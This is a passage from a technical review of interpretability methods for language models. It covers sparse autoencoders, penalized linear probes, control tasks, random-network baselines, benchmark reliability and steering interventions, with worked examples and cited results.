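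Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular latents for formal vocabulary, slang and technology, and that their average activations are:

| | Formal vocabulary | Slang | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal texts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Informal texts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.05 |

If the SAE reconstructs activations exactly, the difference-of-means vector adds formal vocabulary and removes slang in equal amounts. But passing this vector through a ReLU encoder with no constants gives the code (0.6, 0, 0.05), which omits the slang latent and so loses about half of the vector's squared length. A researcher reading this code would wrongly conclude that the vector works only by adding formal words, and steering with the reconstruction would not remove slang. Some latents have near-opposites in the dictionary, as Sun and colleagues found for dense latents, and these can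 stand in for negative coefficients, but most dictionaries don't have an opposite for every latent.

The encoder's constants cause the other problem. They suit ordinary activations, which often share a large average component, but subtracting one class mean from the other cancels that component. If the formal-vocabulary latent has a constant of −0.5, the difference of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.1, and a constant of −0.7 would reduce that to zero. Lengthening the steering vector would therefore change which latents appear in its explanation without changing its direction.

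Encoding the original activations first and then subtracting the average codes, as in the table, fixes both problems. The encoder then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. This requires the original activations, so it does not work for a vector trained with BiPO or RePS unless one compares activations before and after adding the vector.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for steering in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025). They rebuilt activations with an emphasis on the latents that best separate the two classes, then computed a difference of means or a probe from the result. The denoised vectors steered more successfully than the originals. In the example, keeping the first two latents would remove the technology component, which is there only because the formal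 texts happened to discuss technology slightly more often.

If the SAE were exact and we kept every latent unchanged, decoding the difference would return the original difference of means, so the improvement has to come from the changes made to the SAE code. Denoising therefore adds the sparsity assumption that a concept involves few latents in this dictionary. It works well when the discarded latents represent irrelevant differences between the texts, but it may discard part of the concept when absorption has spread it over many specific latents that each fire rarely.

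## Tests that separate the model from the penalty

Sparse probes, SAEs and denoised steering vectors all rely on an assumption that fitting them cannot test. Researchers can test it by changing the penalty, labels, network or data and seeing whether the finding changes. These tests rule out different explanations, so the right test depends on the claim.

### Changing the penalty and the coordinates

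The easiest check is to refit a probe with several penalties and strengths, on both raw and standardized activations. Many papers that do this report only accuracy. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), for example, reports AUROCs of 0.970, 0.972 and 0.972 for a linear probe as the strength of its L2 penalty varied by a factor of 100. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) This is enough for the paper's claim, which is about how much better a linear probe does than methods based on the cosine similarity of activations. A claim about the probe's direction would also require the cosines between the three weight vectors. If the direction changes while accuracy stays the same, the data don't determine the direction, so a claim about any one direction is unsupported.

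The sweep has to cover a wide range of penalty strengths. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one very strong penalty cut a probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8 to 41.8 per cent. A sweep that never produces such a drop may cover only a small part of the range between the best separator and the difference of means.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(4,096π)), or 0.012. A cosine of 0.1 between two probes (an angle of 84°) is well above that, but it may not mean their concepts are related, because an L2 penalty pushes all probes towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. If the penalty confined them to 100 dimensions, unrelated probes would have an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Probes fitted to shuffled labels with the same penalty give a more realistic baseline than random directions. When a probe's direction changes with the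 penalty, refitting on new samples with the penalty fixed shows how much of the change is sampling error.

A low cosine can also exaggerate a disagreement. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.999, probes with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −2.5) have almost the same scores, but the cosine between them is 0.16. The covariance-weighted cosine,

(w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

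is the correlation between the two probes' scores, and here it is 0.99.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares how well weighted and ordinary cosine similarity predict whether a truthfulness probe trained on one kind of text will work on another. The activations have 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The weighted cosine between the original probe and one trained on the new texts explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found the same pattern across models, layers and concepts, and derived it for balanced classes with Gaussian scores.

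Both cosines are worth reporting. When the weighted cosine is high and the ordinary one is low, as in the two-neuron example, the probes use the same information but put their weight on different neurons. The claim that the information is readable then holds under both penalties, but the list of neurons that carry it depends on which penalty was used.

Randomly rotating the activations gives a sharper comparison for claims about single neurons. If an L1 probe limited to ten neurons does much better than one limited to ten axes of a randomly rotated space, the neuron basis suits the concept better than an arbitrary basis. The penalty can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both fits. Other sets of ten neurons might still work as well as the ten the probe chose.

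### Letting the data choose the prior

Cross-validation chooses a penalty by held-out performance, which is little help when performance is flat. A Bayesian alternative is to choose the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. This is the probability of the labels, averaged over all the weight vectors that the prior allows:

p(labels | prior) = ∫ p(labels | w) p(w) dw

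Suppose a noisy measurement of one weight is 3, with noise variance 1. If the weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², the measurement has variance 1 + τ². The probability density at 3 is 0.004 for τ² = 0, 0.081 for τ² = 8 and 0.013 for τ² = 1,000. The narrowest prior makes a measurement of 3 very unlikely, and the broadest spreads probability over too many other values.

The best τ² is the squared measurement minus 1, or zero if that is negative. For a second weight measured at 0.8, the best τ² is zero, which amounts to an infinite penalty and sets the weight to zero. Gaussian priors can therefore produce exact zeros if each weight has its own variance. If the two weights must share one variance, the best τ² is 3.82 and the estimates are 2.38 and 0.63, so the second weight stays nonzero.

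In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) used the Bayesian evidence (marginal likelihood) to choose probes for 28 language tasks. For linear probes that read German parts of speech from BERT, weak penalties led to a wide gap between training and test performance and lowered the evidence. For English parts of speech, they gave each weight its own penalty. The learned penalties fell into two groups, one of which was strong enough to switch its weights off.

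Some weights were also switched off in probes on random vectors, which contained no information about the words, so switched-off weights alone don't show that BERT stores parts of speech in a few entries. A switched-off weight can still matter. If every true weight in the measurement example were 0.5, about 62 per cent of the measurements would fall between −1 and 1, and the method would remove those weights although all the weights matter equally.

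The evidence can only rank the priors that a researcher compares. A family with a separate variance for each weight includes the shared-variance family as a special case, so its highest evidence is always at least as high, and with thousands of variances to tune it can overfit. Immer and colleagues also tested non-linear probes, which had higher evidence than any linear probe on most word-level tasks. If they had compared only linear probes, one of those would have ranked first on these tasks even though a non-linear probe had higher evidence.

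### Random labels

A probe may be accurate because it has memorized its labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing individual words. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags its selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

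| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did equally well on the real task, but they differed greatly in how much they could memorize. L2 weight decay also raised selectivity at some strengths with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

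Selectivity can change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognize there.

A control task can detect memorization only if the memorized labels can help the probe on the test set. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, gave verbs random labels and tested the probes on verbs that were absent from training. The linear probe's control accuracy was about 57 per cent, roughly what it would get by guessing in proportion to the class frequencies. Its selectivity hardly changed with the L2 penalty, rising from 0.420 to at most 0.431, but this design could not have revealed memorization at any penalty strength.

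Even a well-designed control task tests only what a probe can learn. A highly selective probe may still owe its direction to its penalty.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAE researchers can randomize the network instead of the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to pick out the tokens that activated the latent. In many settings this worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

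Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whatever the layer, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text, so an SAE can find a latent that matches a real pattern even in a network that has learned nothing. An accurate description therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it. Agreement between seeds is more sensitive to training, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of it disappeared in a random GPT-2.

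Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and froze part of the SAE at random values. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and compared them with ordinary ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Classification from one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
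| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

With so many latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which may explain why the random SAEs did only slightly worse at classification. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts, such as changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

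Korznikov and colleagues also report that their baselines score about as well as trained SAEs on several measures, such as descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The closest matches generally came from a third baseline, in which each decoder vector could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. This restriction is loose, because a vector that starts perpendicular to a concept can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, and the encoder can learn any direction. The result shows that SAEs can get these scores without accurate decoder vectors, not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

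### Simpler representations

Another control keeps the probe and replaces the language model with something simpler. Researchers have used ridge regression to read the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2, and have taken the results as evidence that it has an internal model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same regressions on static vectors, which summarize the words that a word or a Wikipedia entry appears with. The table gives the share of variance explained for the same held-out items:

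| Representation | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia entry | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

Barenholtz tuned the ridge penalty separately for each representation, so differences in scale should not have distorted the comparison.

Predicting each place's position from its true country alone explains 96 to 97 per cent of the variance, so a high score doesn't require anything as detailed as a map. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every representation did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places.

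The control shows that decoding coordinates doesn't require a model of the world, but not that Llama-2 lacks one. Llama-2's median error was about 760 km, against 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors, even though those vectors were already matched to the correct places. Llama-2's lead might come from word associations richer than those in static vectors, or from something more like a map.

### Does the sparsity assumption improve predictions?

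If SAE latents correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn from fewer examples and be less easily misled by accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets and activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted an L1 probe to them. They compared this probe with methods that used the original activations, including an L2 logistic probe, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

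The researchers chose a method for each dataset by its validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison on mislabelled data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on average.

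They also generalized worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations.

Some apparent wins for SAE probes came from comparing them with weak baselines. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets when every method used only the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when they could use each latent's highest activation across all tokens, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the other probes could also use the whole text. Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results on safety-related datasets for SAE probes that used several tokens and all the latents, but compared them only with single-token probes.

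A result on grammar was more favourable to SAEs. Language models judged about a quarter of the labels in a standard grammar dataset to be wrong. On those sentences, one SAE latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression. SAE training uses no labels, so the latent could not have learned the labellers' mistakes.

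At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar losses in 2025 on one practical task, detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test prompts. Probes on single latents could not fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the test prompts, whether the researchers chose the latents by difference of means or with an L1 penalty.

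The SAE's reconstruction caused part of the problem. A dense probe trained on reconstructed activations lost less than 0.003 AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on new prompts to 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for new prompts, so a better choice of latents could not have closed the gap completely.

An SAE can lose this kind of comparison even if its latents are correct. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent concepts with equal weight, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. A probe limited to 16 latents can explain only 16 per cent of the variance of that sum, while a dense probe can use all 100 concepts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a composite like this, and note that accidental patterns in the training data may also have accurate latents. With enough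 labelled data, even a correct prior adds little. The losses are still a reason not to choose an SAE for these detection tasks. They also remove one possible argument for its sparsity assumption, that it improves predictions.

### Planted concepts and benchmark scores

Researchers can plant concepts in synthetic data and check which ones an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some concepts were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of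 the variance.

The sparsity rule therefore made a large difference that did not show up in explained variance. But TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because the planted concepts were independent and one was active for every five dimensions, whereas an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B has one active latent for every 14 dimensions.

Comparisons on real models depend on benchmarks, which can be unreliable themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests in the SAEBench suite. To measure their noise, he ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the spread he calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable:

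| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Classification from one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading correlation, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one probe but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The most reliable test uses the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected and chooses its L1 penalty by cross-validation. Chanin credits both features.

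The last two tests also had systematic faults. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data and built a perfect one from the planted concepts. On the test of removing a misleading correlation, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. He recommends against using either test. In the earlier work on hedging, a test of removing misleading correlations had favoured giving the inner dictionaries more weight, for no clear reason. A fault in the test could explain this.

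Classification from a few latents tracked the planted truth much better, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87, but it could barely separate variants of one SAE design. When Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. These comparisons used a single language model, and the synthetic data could not test descriptions or fact editing, which need real text or a real model.

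### Intervening on the model

Changing activations along a probe's direction tests whether that direction affects the model's output, which decoding cannot show. The penalty can determine whether a probe passes this test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear probes that differ only in the strength of their ridge penalty. The unpenalized probes decoded the target, but interventions along their directions did not have the intended effect. In a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive training data, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

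The earlier example, with a quiet direction of variance 0.001 and a loud direction of variance 1, shows how this can happen. The unpenalized probe put nearly all its weight on the quiet direction, so a step of length 1 along it moves an activation about 32 standard deviations in the quiet direction and only 0.01 in the loud one. The model has probably never produced such an activation. A step of length 1 along the probe trained with λ = 10 moves the activation about 3.5 standard deviations in the quiet direction and 0.99 in the loud one, close to the concept's own effect of 3.2 and 1.

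This is a reason to prefer the ridge probe's direction for interventions even if we don't believe its prior. But it may not be the only direction that works, because steering vectors that point in quite different directions can have similar effects on the output.

Removing a direction can show that it matters to the network's output, but not that the network depends on it alone. In the experiments described in *Refit the Probe*, deleting the component of a network's activations along a probe's direction reduced accuracy more than deleting any of 200 control directions, but it did not erase the target from the activations. In this test, activations should vary about as much along the control directions as along the probe's, since deleting a direction in which they hardly vary usually has little effect.

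Refitting a probe after the deletion shows how much information remains. Deleting the difference of means is a stricter test than deleting a filter, because it leaves a linear least-squares probe nothing to use on those data. If the network still performs the task, it must be using non-linear information in those activations or information that reaches the output by another route.
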